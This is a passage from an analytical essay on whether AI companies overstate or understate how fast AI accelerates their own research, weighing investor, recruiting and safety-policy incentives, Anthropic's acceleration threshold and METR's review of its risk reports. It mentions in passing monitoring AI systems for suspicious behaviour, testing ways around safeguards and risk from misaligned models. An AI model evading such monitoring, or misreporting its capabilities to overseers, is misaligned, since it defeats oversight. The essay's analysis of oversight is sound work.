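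The managers in Stein's model don't know their company's true prospects any better than investors do, so the incentive to overstate is just as strong for people who are sincerely unsure how much AI helps them. They only need to prefer the best-sounding of several defensible figures. The imagined team of ten had several such figures, so an AI company can easily do this without lying.

Finally, investors have to know how much to subtract, which seems unrealistic. Nobody appears to have estimated *k* or *c* for any AI company. Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of its offering for retail investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and few of them are likely to have compared definitions of uplift before buying.

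Suppose half of companies are cautious and overstate their speedup by 0.3, while the other half are bolder and overstate it by 1.0. Investors can't tell which is which, so they subtract the average, 0.65, from every reported figure. A cautious company with a true speedup of 2.0 reports 2.3 and gets credit for 1.65, while a bolder company with the same speedup reports 3.0 and gets credit for 2.35. Investors are right on average, but they still give the bolder company credit for 0.7 more. This version seems to me closer to the real market than the one in which investors know how much each company exaggerates.

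### Evidence from share offerings

Researchers can't yet test any of this on speedup claims, but they have studied for decades whether companies inflate their profits before selling shares. They usually look at *accruals*, the part of reported profit that hasn't arrived as cash, such as the profit on a sale that a customer will pay for next year. Managers have some discretion over accruals, so unusually high ones may be a sign of inflated profits.

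Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings*, studied companies with unusually high accruals in the year they went public. Over the next three years, shares in the quarter of companies that used accruals most aggressively returned about 20% less than shares in the quarter that used them most conservatively. The natural interpretation is that managers inflated profits, investors believed them, and share prices fell as the truth came out. If so, investors didn't discount the reported profits enough, and companies gained more from exaggerating than they do in Stein's model.

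Later work has challenged both parts of that account. *Do Firms Mislead Investors by Overstating Earnings before Seasoned Equity Offerings?* (Shivakumar, 2000) studied companies that were already public and were selling more shares. It found that they did overstate their profits, but that investors expected this and lowered the price they would pay when a company announced an offering, which is very nearly Stein's equilibrium. *Earnings Quality at Initial Public Offerings* (Ball and Shivakumar, 2008) questioned whether companies going public inflate their profits at all. It found that British companies reported more conservatively as a listing approached, and attributed this to closer scrutiny. Armstrong, Foster and Taylor (2016) argued that high accruals in newly public companies mostly reflect ordinary growth, as the companies spend the money they have just raised.

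The scrutiny argument probably matters most for AI companies, because scrutiny covers their accounts much better than their blog posts. At Davos, for example, Amodei put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at about $10 billion, but the S-1 figure is $4.6 billion. He was probably quoting a *run rate*, which projects the latest pace of sales over a full year. The growth rates in the filing imply sales of about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $8 billion a year, and sales were rising fast, so a run rate near $10 billion by the end of December is plausible. Still, a listener who took his figure for the year's revenue would have thought it was about twice as high as it was, until the filing gave the correct figure.

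The first version of the S-1 contained full accounts only up to June, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter. Mowshowitz didn't believe the accusation, since the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing. A week later, and more than two weeks before it priced the shares, Anthropic published the third-quarter results, including the operating loss and the sharp slowdown in growth. No comparable process forces a company to correct a speedup figure.

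### The fall in AI shares

Anthropic went public during a bad autumn for AI shares. On 19 November, the day it began trading, worries about AI pushed the main US indexes to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). A fall like this changes the incentive to exaggerate in two opposite ways.

When investors' enthusiasm fades, a company has to sell more of itself to raise the same amount. Raising $81 billion takes about 5.4% of the company at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and 10.8% at half that valuation, so anything that props up the price becomes more valuable to the existing owners. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) models managers whose company has lost value for reasons they privately know to be temporary. These managers cut investment to boost profits and show that the company is sound, which strong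 companies don't need to do. If this carries over to AI, the companies most tempted to publish a dramatic speedup would be those in the middle, with decent prospects that investors have started to doubt.

On the other hand, nervous investors may stop responding to such claims. In the simple model, if *k* falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the company inflates its claims by 0.15 instead of 0.3. Investors who worry about how AI companies will pay for their data centres will want to hear about cash, which a faster research team doesn't bring in unless it leads to sales fairly soon.

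My guess would be that a fall makes companies keener to impress investors while making speedup figures a worse way to do it.

Anthropic's listing provides little evidence of an incentive to overstate progress, because the company had little trouble attracting buyers. It priced its shares above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at just over $97 on the first day. OpenAI is more exposed to that incentive, since it plans to list in 2027 and doesn't know what the market will be like then. Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, and OpenAI would benefit as a future seller if buyers believed him.

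### Are the claims just advertising?

Some critics think that investors should treat nearly everything AI companies publish about their progress as advertising. *Russell’s Teapot*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, accuses AI executives of making "unfalsifiable predictions" to keep investors enthralled, and says that Silicon Valley's timelines follow its fundraising needs. On this view, even warnings of disaster help to sell shares, because a technology that could end the world must be powerful.

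Companies sometimes publish large claims around the time they seek investment. According to SmarterX, Anthropic's June essay on recursive self-improvement, with its figures on AI-written code, came out alongside the announcement of the confidential filing. But one coincidence is weak evidence, because the company was raising money or preparing to for nearly the whole year. Anthropic also spent over $3 billion on ordinary marketing in the first half of 2026, Garfinkle notes.

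INET went further and argued that no AI company had a feasible path to profit. It said flat monthly fees didn't cover the cost of serving heavy users, and charging by use would put customers off because they couldn't predict their bills. Anthropic's accounts are strong evidence against this. Huxiu reports that 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from charging by use, and revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times that of a year earlier. Tully adds that the business generated $3.9 billion of cash from operations in that half-year. Customers have clearly been willing to pay by use, though the third-quarter loss and the $895 billion of commitments leave room for doubt about lasting profits.

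INET's claim that the current approach to AI had reached a dead end has also held up poorly, since OpenAI's agents finished long research tasks unaided much more often in October than in March. And some of the predictions are falsifiable, because Amodei's forecast at Davos and OpenAI's target for a research intern both came with dates.

Revenue can't show how much AI has sped up research, however. It is good evidence that the products are useful, which makes it more believable that AI also helps the company's own researchers. But revenue would grow in much the same way whether AI had made research 1.2 times as fast or twice as fast, and an investor in "closing the loop" is paying for that difference. The advertising view is wrong if it means that the claims are baseless, but it does give good reason to expect companies to pick the more flattering of two defensible figures. Stein's model predicts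 the same without assuming that anyone is cynical.

### Outside capital and existing profits

Stein predicts more distortion at companies with little *financial slack*, meaning cash or income that lets them invest without selling shares. By this test, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI researchers should feel the least pressure, because their parent companies can pay for much of the work with profits from advertising and other businesses. OpenAI should feel more, because it has not yet gone public. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which has just raised a very large sum from the public.

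Another reason to expect restraint from a laboratory inside a profitable company is that its funder can see its work. Stein suggests that managers have less need to impress the stock market when their funders are well informed. Hassabis has to persuade Google's management, which can examine DeepMind's experiments, whereas Amodei has had to persuade investors who mostly can't examine Anthropic's. Google and Meta still have to consider their share prices and justify enormous AI spending to shareholders, so their incentive to overstate progress is weaker but doesn't disappear.

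The companies' publications are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic and OpenAI have released detailed figures on how AI speeds up their research, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published a comparable estimate of their overall speedup. But xAI's lack of an estimate doesn't fit the pattern especially well, and a company might withhold one to protect its secrets. The comparison also covers only five companies, which differ in many ways besides their funding. And Anthropic estimated its overall speedup at less than twofold in April, when it had a strong financial incentive to report fast progress.

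Changes in a single company's claims over time would be more informative. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the offering, by Mowshowitz's count, and now has over $200 billion. That is plenty of money for the next year or two, though it covers less than a quarter of what the company has promised to spend. If the need for capital drives the claims, Anthropic's should become somewhat more modest after November 2026, and OpenAI's should become bolder as its listing approaches.

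## Why competition for researchers rewards large claims

Even a well-funded company can be short of researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* describes the same few hundred people moving among the leading AI companies. A reputation for fast progress may help a company attract and keep these people, and publishing a large speedup figure is an easy way to build that reputation.

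### The market since Meta's 2025 offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a research group called Meta Superintelligence Labs and tried to hire its rivals' best researchers for it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, met potential recruits at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Within two weeks, Meta had hired eight researchers from OpenAI, according to *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026).

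Press reports put the largest signing bonuses at $100 million, but the people involved disagree about that number. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said the offers were real and cheap compared with the value at stake. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. 宁 attributes the high prices to companies bidding according to what they would lose if a rival got the person. One failed training run can waste more money than a well-paid researcher earns in a year, so paying millions for someone who can prevent it isn't extravagant.

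Most pay at Anthropic now comes in shares. Fortune (2026) reported base salaries above $400,000. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, reports from the amended S-1 that Anthropic's 5,300 employees cost it more than $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion in share-based pay. That averages roughly $830,000 a year in shares per employee, and leading researchers presumably get far more.

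AI researchers change employers often. Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 for the start-up Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026, and had joined Meta by August, Axios reported. Its article *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) adds that Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic that summer. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to data 宁 cites.

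The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, but Anthropic's research staff also grew by about 150%. If a team grows from 100 to 250 people in a year, at least 150 of them have been there for less than a year, so the median would be below one year even if nobody had left. Retention rates show more directly how many researchers stay. Fortune (2025) reported these rates for people hired over the previous two years: 80% at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

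Anthropic's S-1 shows how much the company depends on its staff. 梁 (2026) notes in *Anthropic招股书里的秘密* that it plans to spend part of the money from its listing on hiring and keeping skilled people. It also boasts of industry-leading retention and of being the only large AI company whose founders have all stayed, in passages that 鲍 translates in *Anthropic IPO招股书八大看点*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. Employees have a special class of shares with votes on certain matters, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust that chooses most of the board.

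### The recruiting argument

The case that this market encourages overstatement goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers want to work where AI is advancing fastest.
2. Their pay depends on the share price, which rises when investors believe that progress is fast.
3. People outside a company can't check how fast its research is going.
4. So a company can attract recruits and keep staff by claiming more acceleration than it has.

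There is decent evidence that researchers care about more than pay. Axios found that they also want computing power, influence over what gets built, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Meta's trouble keeping researchers it had paid so much to hire also suggests that money isn't enough, though they may have left because of the management or the projects. Many researchers believe that their work could determine which company develops transformative AI first, which gives them a reason to join the company that seems closest.

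However, published speedup figures probably explain little of the difference in retention. Anthropic already had the highest retention in August 2025, well before it published its estimates for Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind was only two points behind, apparently without publishing any such figures.

Anthropic has a particular reason to appeal to candidates in ways other than pay. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it doesn't negotiate offers. If a candidate hesitates, Anthropic can't offer more money, but it can talk about its mission or how close it is to an important advance.

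### What a rising share price does for staff

A company's claims about its progress make an offer of shares more attractive only if the recruit expects the share price to rise further, which usually means believing the claims more than investors do. If the price has already risen because investors believe the claims, a recruit offered $2 million of shares gets fewer of them.

Attracting researchers with the prospect of shares gaining value was easier before Anthropic went public, because its official valuation could be months out of date. *Anthropic招股书里最值得看的14个细节*, by 龙, reports that the valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May. A recruit who expected this rise would have wanted shares at the February price, and Axios reports that some researchers wanted to join Anthropic or OpenAI before a listing.

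The effect on existing staff is stronger. Suppose someone joined in February and was due $2 million of shares over four years, or $500,000 a year. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of November's offering, each year's shares would be worth almost $2 million (somewhat less after allowing for newly issued shares). A rival would have to offer about four times as much as in February to match them. A rising share price, whatever its cause, therefore helps a company keep its staff. A falling price makes them easier to poach, which gives companies another reason to want good news in a bad autumn for AI shares.

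Employees gain most from an exaggerated claim if it raises the share price shortly before they sell and the correction comes afterwards. Those who plan to hold their shares for years have much less to gain. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so staff usually have to wait until the company arranges for investors to buy some of them or goes public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* pointed out in June that a listing could let employees cash in.

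A source told Axios that Amodei worried about new hires coming for the pay instead of the mission. If he is right, the share price matters more for recruiting than it used to, and the wish to work where progress is fastest matters less. Amodei has pledged to give away 80% of his own wealth, which weakens his personal motive to inflate the share price, but not the company's.

### What insiders can see

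A company can't easily mislead its staff about work they do themselves. According to the S-1 passages that 鲍 translates, Amodei speaks to all of Anthropic's employees about every two weeks, and employees debate the company's trade-offs in open internal forums. With this much open discussion, the company probably couldn't keep repeating a figure that most employees knew to be false for long.

An engineer who sees an agent finish a day's work in an hour still doesn't know whether the company's models are improving twice as fast as last year, or how much of the improvement came from extra computing power. METR had access to internal data, but Tadepalli disputes its answer about computing power. Staff can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work. So a company can overstate how much its progress has sped up without most of its employees knowing.

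Employees who suspect an overstatement have a financial reason to keep quiet. An employee with $5 million of shares would lose $50,000 if a correction lowered the share price by 1%. Their colleagues would also lose money, so they would probably dislike the correction, and the law may not protect the person who makes it.

Still, AI researchers have been quite willing to criticise their employers. The Next Web reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter warning that development could outpace control, and *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a revolt inside their companies. Owning shares clearly hasn't kept everyone silent. But a warning that AI is advancing dangerously fast doesn't correct an exaggerated speedup figure, and may make it more believable. The test would be whether employees also speak up when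 they think progress is slower than their company claims.

Recruits can ask friends who work at the company, and people who move as often as Metz must have friends nearly everywhere. Researchers also pass on technical secrets. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* reports that some researchers in China tell rivals about their team's methods in job interviews. One headhunter there estimated that only about 200 people in the country could lead a large training run. A company would struggle to convince a group that small that it is much further ahead than it is.

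Friends at a company are imperfect sources, since they may own shares and see only part of the company. Still, the experienced researchers whom companies want most are better able than other outsiders to check a company's claims. Checking is harder for new PhDs, such as those who queued at OpenAI's booth in July, and for people from other fields. If exaggeration helps with recruiting, it probably helps mostly with them.

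### When a large claim puts people off

A claim that AI will soon do AI research implies that human researchers' expertise will soon be worth less. According to Axios, some researchers already see a "narrowing window" for earning a premium for theirs. A dramatic speedup figure makes that window look narrower, which could make them hurry to take a well-paid job. Someone at the start of a career might instead choose another field, especially after hearing Noam Brown's remark about interns.

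Other candidates may be frightened. Anthropic says in its S-1 that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It also warns of catastrophic risks and says this concern exists even "within our organization", as Nolan reports. The State of AI, a small news site, covered a resignation from Anthropic over such risks. It suggested that a company that deliberately recruits people who take extinction seriously will sometimes see them act on that concern.

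Yet Anthropic seems to want those people. One applicant told Axios that an interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. A candidate who thinks that powerful AI is dangerous and coming soon may well want to work on it from the inside, and a large acceleration figure makes that work seem more urgent. Alarming claims may therefore affect which people apply more than how many apply.

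### How hiring and valuation feed each other

A high valuation makes it cheaper to pay people in shares. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic awards about $4.4 billion of share-based pay a year, or 0.3% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. At February's valuation, the same pay would have been 1.2% of the company, so the existing owners would have given up a stake four times as large.

Cash is less of a constraint for Anthropic. 杨 reports that staff costs, including share-based pay, came to 15% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, and the listing has left the company with plenty of cash. Further fundraising would do little for its ability to pay salaries. A start-up with no revenue, however, may need a higher valuation to make competitive offers at all.

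Prominent hires may in turn support the valuation. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May, and Jumper announced his move in June. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) quotes a commentator who concluded that Anthropic must have some astonishing secret because so many people were joining. An investor could easily draw the same conclusion.

This reasoning is sound if the recruits had good private information, perhaps from friends at the company. But if they joined because they believed a published claim, or hoped other people would believe it and push up the share price, their arrival isn't independent evidence that the claim is true. An investor who already believes the claim and treats the hires as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice.

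The loop's effect depends on how strong each step is. Suppose a claim raises a company's value by 10%, the higher value attracts hires who add another 1%, and each further round adds a tenth as much as the one before. The total increase is then about 11.1%, so the loop has added only about a ninth to the original effect. If each round added half as much as the one before, the total would be 20%. Nobody seems to have measured this for an AI company. The smaller figure looks more realistic for Anthropic, since it can already afford almost anyone it wants and one more famous researcher is unlikely to change its $1.5 trillion valuation much.

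### Separating recruiting from fundraising

No study appears to isolate the effect of recruiting on the acceleration figures that companies publish. Doing so with public data would be hard because hiring, valuations, revenue and probably the true pace of research all rose together in 2026.

The public evidence counts somewhat against recruiting as the main cause. Meta has recruited as aggressively as anyone, and Google has lost some of its best-known researchers, yet neither seems to have published figures like Anthropic's. Anthropic already had the best retention of the four companies in 2025. The need for outside capital fits this pattern better. OpenAI announced its goal of an automated research intern a few months after Meta hired away eight of its researchers, which is consistent with the recruiting argument, but OpenAI also needed investors' money at the time. The public evidence may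 also be incomplete, because companies may save their boldest claims for private conversations with candidates.

AI companies' hiring records could show whether large claims help them recruit researchers. An analyst could compare how often candidates with offers from two companies chose one of them in the weeks before and after that company published a major claim. If claims attract candidates because outsiders can't check them, the effect should be larger among candidates who knew nobody at the company.

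Even a clear effect wouldn't prove that companies inflate their figures to recruit. Proof would require internal drafts that show which figures a company considered and why it chose the ones it published. Without such drafts, a researcher could check whether the companies that lost the most people in sudden hiring raids, like Meta's in 2025, then switched to more flattering measures while their need for capital stayed about the same. The dates of employee share sales would also help, since claims that cluster just before them would suggest the motive was the staff's financial interest more than recruiting.

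## Why companies may also understate acceleration

AI companies also have reasons to prefer reporting a small speedup. If a company reports a large one, regulators may want to slow it down, rivals may want to copy whatever caused the speedup, and the company's own safety policy may impose extra duties on it.

### What a doubling triggers

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains such an acceleration threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which its newest model doesn't seem close to doing. The other is to observe or expect "as much progress in one year" as the company would otherwise make in two. This second way also requires that automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling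 and that the trend seems likely to lead to still more acceleration.

These conditions leave a lot of room for judgement. The policy compares the current pace both with what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest pace it sustained before AI helped much. Suppose a company's models used to gain 12 points a year on a benchmark scale, with one good year of 15, and now gain 27. That is 2.25 times the usual pace but only 1.8 times the best one, so the company hasn't met the threshold. If the models gained 32 points, the company could still attribute nearly all of the increase to new computing power. A company that wants to stay below the threshold may be able to do so by choosing a defensible baseline or a defensible explanation for the increase.

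Once it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bug hunters do. These measures would take money and researchers' time but wouldn't require Anthropic to stop training models. In the policy, Anthropic also makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

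A fixed cost at a threshold gives only some companies a reason to understate. In the earlier simple model, a company's price rises by 0.6 for each unit of speedup it reports. If reporting 2.0 or more also costs it 0.3 in extra duties, then, ignoring the cost of misreporting, a company with a true speedup of 2.1 gets 0.6 × 2.1 − 0.3 = 0.96 by reporting the truth and almost 1.2 by reporting just under 2. At 2.5 the two options are worth the same, and above that the company does better by reporting the full figure. So only companies between 2.0 and 2.5 gain by understating because of the duties, while a company at 1.6 still gains by exaggerating as long as it stays below 2. Outsiders should be most suspicious of reported figures just below 2.

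### Regulators, rivals and the public

Outside reaction could hurt a company more than the duties would. When METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, AP's headline mentioned calls for a slowdown (AP, 2026). Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. A company that wants to avoid such attention has a reason to keep its estimate below two, or to keep quiet about it.

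Companies also withhold information to keep it from rivals, which doesn't always make progress look slower. According to METR, Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the safety policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. This reason is believable, since a rival that learned which methods had worked could avoid many failed experiments. But a company with weak evidence could give the same reason, and readers would have no way to tell the difference.

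Keeping whole models secret tends to make a company's progress look slower, even if the company doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included in the trend. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

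### The August 2026 risk report

The best-documented case of possible understatement is the risk report Anthropic published that month. In it, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic also gave METR a private version of the report. Brinsa writes that the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

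METR calculated that one of the private version's leading indicators (signs of faster research that appear before the finished models do) implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", meaning the acceleration threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed it.

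The public wording agreed with Anthropic's central estimate but could easily have misled people. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) told investors that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though not twice as fast. A reader might reasonably guess 1.5 times the earlier speed. That guess would capture only about half of the increase if the true figure was 1.97, but it would be fairly close if the figure was 1.7, which is possible given Anthropic's own doubts about its estimate.

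Readers also couldn't tell from the wording that the company was getting close to the threshold. In April, Anthropic had also said its speedup was less than two, and Greenblatt guessed at the time that it was about 1.2. Since "less than two" covers both 1.2 and 1.97, a reader who compared the two documents could not have seen an increase from one to the other.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows why it left the fuller wording out of the public version. Protecting secrets seems a weak explanation, because an overall factor doesn't tell a rival how to achieve it. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarm or stay clear of the threshold, but an editor may also have just wanted a simple sentence. Anthropic gave the private version to an evaluator that controlled its own conclusions and was likely to notice the difference, which makes deliberate concealment seem less likely.

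In the same report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios noted. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was glad to find a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to disclose. But Mowshowitz was assuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it", and METR's review makes that a little harder to accept.

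Anthropic had to judge the cause of the speedup as well as its size. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, but thought its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. It had also credited human research for the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview, but conceded that it could not substantiate this publicly without revealing sensitive details. These judgements may be correct, but they matter because the threshold requires AI to be a plausible cause.

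Anthropic also sets the threshold. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report, and Cotra dates the current policy to July. A company that sets its own threshold could move it whenever its AI came close to meeting it. There is no sign that Anthropic changed its threshold for that reason, and it declared the new one met within four months.

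Errors in an earlier report had also made the risk seem lower. In February, Anthropic argued, partly based on a staff survey, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer to one question as a negative one. METR also thought that the survey was too small and that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

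The one miscounted answer looks more like a careless mistake than a deliberate one. Still, both reports made acceleration look less important than METR thought the evidence justified. METR was reviewing them as arguments that risk was low, so it was more likely to catch understatement than exaggeration. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have let an outsider publish a similar comparison of their public and private speedup estimates, so it is impossible to say whether Anthropic's August report is typical of the industry.

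### Declaring the threshold met

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amendment to its S-1. Zinner traces how the wording changed in the weeks before the listing:

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in time, and "may imminently meet" the threshold. |
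| 10 November | It had met the threshold. |

The last version came five days after METR published its findings and nine days before the shares began trading. Anthropic said that its decision rested on its "overall rate of progress" and on the models it expected to build, and not on anything it had seen current models do. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both documents can be right, because one describes a single model and the other describes how the company expects its research to progress.

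There is good reason to count expected acceleration, because benchmark scores show that research has sped up only after it has produced a better model, which may by then be helping to build the next one. A company that waited to observe a doubling would start its precautions late.

But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of the redactions.

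Basing the declaration on expectations also let Anthropic accept the threshold without saying it had already crossed it. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. If she is right, even the November declaration understated the company's acceleration. But the declaration, made in a document meant for prospective investors, will have raised expectations too high if the future models disappoint.

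How Anthropic made the announcement doesn't clearly point to either motive. Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page, which is strange if the company wanted to impress people with the threshold. But the announcement appeared in the prospectus for a record share offering, which is a bad place to hide anything. The most likely explanation is probably that METR had just published its findings, and a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to keep its disclosures up to date.

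### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics of Anthropic think that admitting to dangerous acceleration helps it sell its products, whereas this section has so far assumed that such admissions hurt a company.

Their main example is *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's early June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement. Alongside figures on AI-written code, Anthropic described a test of whether Claude could do open-ended research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine AI agents working in parallel closed 97% of the performance gap on a safety research problem, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a normal week, and cost roughly $18,000. Anthropic then argued that the world needs a way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, with several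 companies in several countries stopping under the same conditions and checking that the others had stopped.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, explains why observers were suspicious. Anthropic published its essay days after confidentially filing its S-1 and within a month of overtaking OpenAI as the most valuable AI company. At that point, a warning that also made Claude sound extraordinary could help sell shares. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had previously accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it used safety as an excuse for rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this accusation.

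The critics' best argument is that Anthropic gave up very little by proposing the pause. It would stop only if its main competitors did too, and Nolan thought such an agreement unlikely with three of the companies heading for the stock market, so the pause would probably never take effect. A few months earlier, in February, Anthropic had also dropped a demanding commitment, its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". That may be true, since a pause by one company could simply let another take the lead.

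Calls for a pause invite regulation and may worry investors who are paying for growth, which counts against the reply that the essay was a roundabout way to sell shares. If Anthropic had only wanted to look impressive, it could have published the productivity figures and left out the danger, much as Friar did when she cited OpenAI's 3.1 workdays in an essay about the company's business. The essay also included some unflattering details. Staff thought Claude's code had been "somewhat worse" than people's until late 2025, and Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot. In one of the essay's three scenarios, progress stalls.

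Mowshowitz adds that people inside the companies had been saying openly for some time that progress was alarmingly fast, and that outsiders should have believed them. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Six weeks before METR published its assessment, Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its system card for another model, Opus 5.5. If METR's figure of about two is right, taking the company's claims literally would have been more accurate than dismissing them as advertising. But METR also said that 1.3 wouldn't have surprised it, and if the true figure is 1.3, Greenblatt was closer.

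Even if the warnings were accurate, that wouldn't show why Anthropic published them. A true claim can be good marketing.

### Telling a sincere warning from a sales pitch

A warning is evidence of sincerity only if publishing it would lose an insincere company money. Suppose a warning raises a company's value by $20 billion because it impresses investors, and lowers it by $5 billion because they expect more regulation. A cynical company would publish it as readily as a worried one, so readers would learn nothing about motives. If the expected cost of regulation were $30 billion, only a company that cared about something besides its share price would publish it. Nobody knows the real figures for Anthropic's essay, and the disagreement between its critics and defenders is mostly about which case is closer to the truth.

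Actions that require a company to give something up, whatever its rivals do, are more useful evidence. Anthropic presumably gave up some revenue by holding back the model stronger than Mythos. But this is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies can have other reasons to keep a model to themselves, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to stop rivals learning from it, and Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development more broadly.

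Comparing Anthropic's private statements with its public ones is a better test. If its warnings were mainly marketing, it should sound more dramatic in public than in private. In August it did the opposite, telling the public that its speedup was less than twofold while admitting privately that it might be higher. This is some of the best evidence that the warnings weren't mainly marketing, though a company that exaggerated in essays and understated in risk reports would have produced the same result. Comparing the June essay with its drafts, or with what executives were telling each other at the time, would be more decisive.

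Another test would be how Anthropic reacts if its research slows down. A company that sincerely fears rapid acceleration should be happy to announce that the acceleration has stopped, while one that uses acceleration to sell shares would probably change the subject. Lobbying would also be a test, since support for rules that would hurt Anthropic more than its competitors would be hard to explain as regulatory capture.

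### Different documents for different readers

The balance of incentives should depend on who reads a document and what happens if it contains a large figure:

| Document | Main readers | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and interviews | Investors, recruits, journalists | Overstatement |
| Risk reports | Safety reviewers, regulators | Understatement, especially just above a threshold |
| System cards | Customers, researchers, regulators | Unclear |
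| S-1 | Investors and their lawyers | Overstatement in the business plan, caution in the risk section |

Anthropic's publications fit this fairly well. The June essay featured the staff survey's fourfold figure, while the August risk report featured a factor below two. Both figures may be accurate, but they reached different readers. The difference also has an innocent explanation, which is that the safety policy defines its threshold by overall progress, so a risk report has to discuss overall progress whether or not the figure is flattering. The April system card also gave both figures in the same passage.

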